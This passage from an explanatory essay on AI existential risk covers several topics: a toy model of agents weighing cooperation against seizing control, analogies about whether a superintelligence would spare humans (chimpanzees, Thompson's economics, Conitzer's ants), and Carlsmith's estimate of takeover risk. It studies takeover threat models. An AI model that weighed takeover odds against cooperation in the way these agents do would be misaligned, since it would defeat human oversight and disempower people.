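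| Agent's goal | Cooperate | Seize control, 1% chance | Seize control, 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | **10** | **600** |
| Capped at 2 units | **1** | 0.02 | **1.2** |
| Linear, with harm counted as 950 | **1** | 0.5 | **30** |
| Linear, with harm counted as 2,000 | **1** | −10 | −600 |

Three of the four agents cooperate when their chance of success is 1 per cent, but only the agent that gives great weight to harm still cooperates at 60 per cent. The capped agent would stop cooperating once its chance of success passed 50 per cent, and the agent that counts harm as 950 would stop at 2 per cent. A weak system's good behaviour may therefore be poor evidence of how it would behave if it became strong, even if it has never tried to deceive anyone.

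People could make the capped agent safer by offering it more for cooperating. If cooperation brought 2 units instead of 1, a takeover could never be worth more to it than cooperating. This would not work with the linear agent, which would still prefer a takeover if it had a good enough chance of getting 1,000 units. The example leaves out important factors, such as punishment for failed attempts and values that forbid certain acts regardless of the outcome. It also doesn't show which of these agents developers will build.

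### Our treatment of chimpanzees

Much of the harm people have done to chimpanzees comes from competition for land. Farmers, loggers and mining companies want the land or timber in the forests where chimpanzees live. Hunters have also killed many chimpanzees for meat, and people have infected others with diseases. Hardly anyone involved wanted there to be fewer chimpanzees. This part of the analogy best fits premise 5 because it shows how a more powerful species can devastate a weaker one without hostility.

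But people also protect some chimpanzees. Governments have created national parks and banned hunting, charities run sanctuaries for orphaned chimpanzees, and medical researchers have almost entirely stopped experimenting on the species. Jane Goodall, who began studying wild chimpanzees in 1960, spent much of her life campaigning for them. If a superintelligence cared about us even as much as people care about chimpanzees, it might let us live.

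An optimist can go further and argue that people neglect chimpanzees mainly because human attention is limited. Goodall could speak up for chimpanzees, but she lacked the means to keep them all safe forever. A brilliant mathematician may do nothing for the environment because mathematics takes up all her time. A superintelligence could attend to far more things at once, so it might look after us along with everything else it valued.

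One reply is that attention isn't the main problem. Most people, including very intelligent ones, care about chimpanzees a little and about other things much more, so they accept the loss of a forest in exchange for cheaper food or timber. More attention would not change that preference. A superintelligence might also lack the sympathy that moved Goodall, since humans and chimpanzees inherited similar brains and emotions from a common ancestor and an AI did not. It might pick up some humanlike concern from its training, but nobody knows how much would survive as it became more capable.

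Whether slight concern for us would be enough depends largely on how much a superintelligence would have to give up to spare us. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that could use the rest of the solar system might leave us our planet while giving up almost nothing. But it would probably start on the Earth, where it would need our land and power stations, and where we might still be able to stop it. It would have to give up the most to spare us at that stage. In the invented example, the agent that counted harm as 950 cared about people a great deal and would still have taken over if it had a 60 per cent chance of success.

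A superintelligence that cared only slightly about humans might also preserve very little of what we value. People who want chimpanzees to survive are often satisfied with a few reserves and zoos, and a superintelligence might similarly keep some humans alive and comfortable in a small part of the world. That would be much better than extinction, but humanity would still be disempowered.

### Spared for what we produce

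A superintelligence might also keep us alive out of self-interest. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) considers one that wants to make paperclips, gives human welfare no weight and needs zinc that people own. It will buy the zinc rather than steal it if people can punish theft severely enough.

Thompson then considers cases in which people have less power. If they cannot punish a superintelligence but can move to a rival's territory, it has a reason to limit what it takes so that its workers stay. If they cannot leave either, a patient superintelligence would still take only part of what they produce, as a sensible autocrat taxes his subjects without ruining them. Even one with no long-term stake in humanity cannot steal goods that nobody has made yet, so people might get it to pay in advance by threatening to produce only what they need to survive. Thompson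 concludes that the worst outcome requires a superintelligence that people can neither punish nor escape and that is too short-sighted to care about future production.

This is a useful correction to the idea that an indifferent superintelligence would always kill everyone at once. An early superintelligence might well need human miners, engineers and electricians. But the argument depends on people continuing to produce something it could not get more easily without us. A superintelligence that could build robots to mine zinc would have little reason to feed human miners. American farmers and carriers had reason to keep their horses healthy, but that didn't protect horses once tractors and lorries could do the work. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million in 1915 to about 3 million by 1960.

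Even if Thompson is right, people living under a rational autocrat they could never remove would have lost control of their future. His argument is therefore a better objection to warnings of extinction than to warnings of permanent disempowerment.

### Humans who serve ants

Even an AI's total concern for us might not be enough. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines that ants had somehow got humans to serve their interests, and asks what the ants could have told the humans to do. Each version of the scenario is a short memoir by one of the humans.

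In one memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, but they never study disease, so they cannot stop an epidemic that destroys the colonies. In another, humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near ant colonies, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the ants. The ants could not have forbidden this, because they have no concept of a farm. When humans may take only actions that ants would recognise, they can lead an infected ant away from its colony but cannot use a fungicide. In another memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and decides to send some ants travelling at close to the speed of light.

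Conitzer thinks every version leaves something badly wrong, and he takes this as a warning about AI that is as far above us as we are above ants. His humans are devoted to the ants, so the memoirs do not show whether slight concern would be enough. They do suggest that concern helps only if it is directed at the right things, and an agent that cared about us only slightly would have less reason to find out what those things are.

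The comparison with ants probably exaggerates our difficulty. Ants can't tell anyone that they don't want to die of a fungus, whereas people can say that they want to live, to be free and to hear about any major plan before it starts. A superintelligence would have options we hadn't thought of, but it could describe many of them to us and ask. Conitzer himself suggests that many researchers may have in mind a more modest AI, whose decisions people could understand with enough help. With that kind of AI, whether it cared enough to ask would matter more than whether we could understand the question.

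### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of about 5 per cent risk comes from multiplying the probabilities of six premises about what will happen by 2070. The premises concern AI systems that make plans, understand what they would gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. Each probability is conditional on all the earlier premises being true.

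| Premise | Probability | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| It will be possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It will be much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
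| This will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He gave the premise about difficulty only a 40 per cent probability, because tests might reveal many problems before anyone used a system, and because training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot. He also thought it far from certain that a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into a total loss of control. A disaster on that scale, roughly six times as costly as Hurricane Katrina, could make governments act.

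Carlsmith called the 5 per cent "highly-unstable". When he put low and high values into every row, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. Modest changes are enough to reach his May 2022 figure of more than 10 per cent. For example, adding ten percentage points to each of the first five probabilities gives 12 per cent.

Some critics think multiplying the probabilities of premises in this way makes almost any danger look small. Yudkowsky calls the mistake the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". People rarely feel comfortable giving a premise more than 90 per cent, and if six premises each get 90 per cent, the chance that all six are true comes to only 53 per cent. People may also forget to assume that the earlier premises are true when they estimate each later one. Suppose two premises each have a 50 per cent chance, but both depend on whether AI is hard to control, so they are either both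 true or both false. The chance that both are true is 50 per cent, but someone who treated them as unrelated would multiply and get 25 per cent.

Carlsmith knew of this complaint and tested his result against it. He reduced the argument to three premises, assigned them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got a product of about 5 per cent. He also restated both versions as reasons why things would go well, with the same result. This is only mild evidence that the number of steps did not produce the low figure, because he already had his first answer in mind and doubted that the exercise removed much bias. He also pointed out that a short argument can hide steps that a longer one makes visible.

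The complaint is partly right, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, a company might build a power-seeking system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith accepted that the product of his probabilities was a lower bound for this reason, but he would have added only a percentage point or two.

The individual probabilities matter much more than the number of premises. Someone who considers the first two premises settled and keeps Carlsmith's other figures would get about 10 per cent. If they also gave 90 per cent to each of the next three premises, they would get 69 per cent. Someone persuaded by Thorstad's objections to give only 10 per cent to the premise about trillion-dollar damage, but who kept the rest of Carlsmith's 2021 figures, would get less than 1 per cent.
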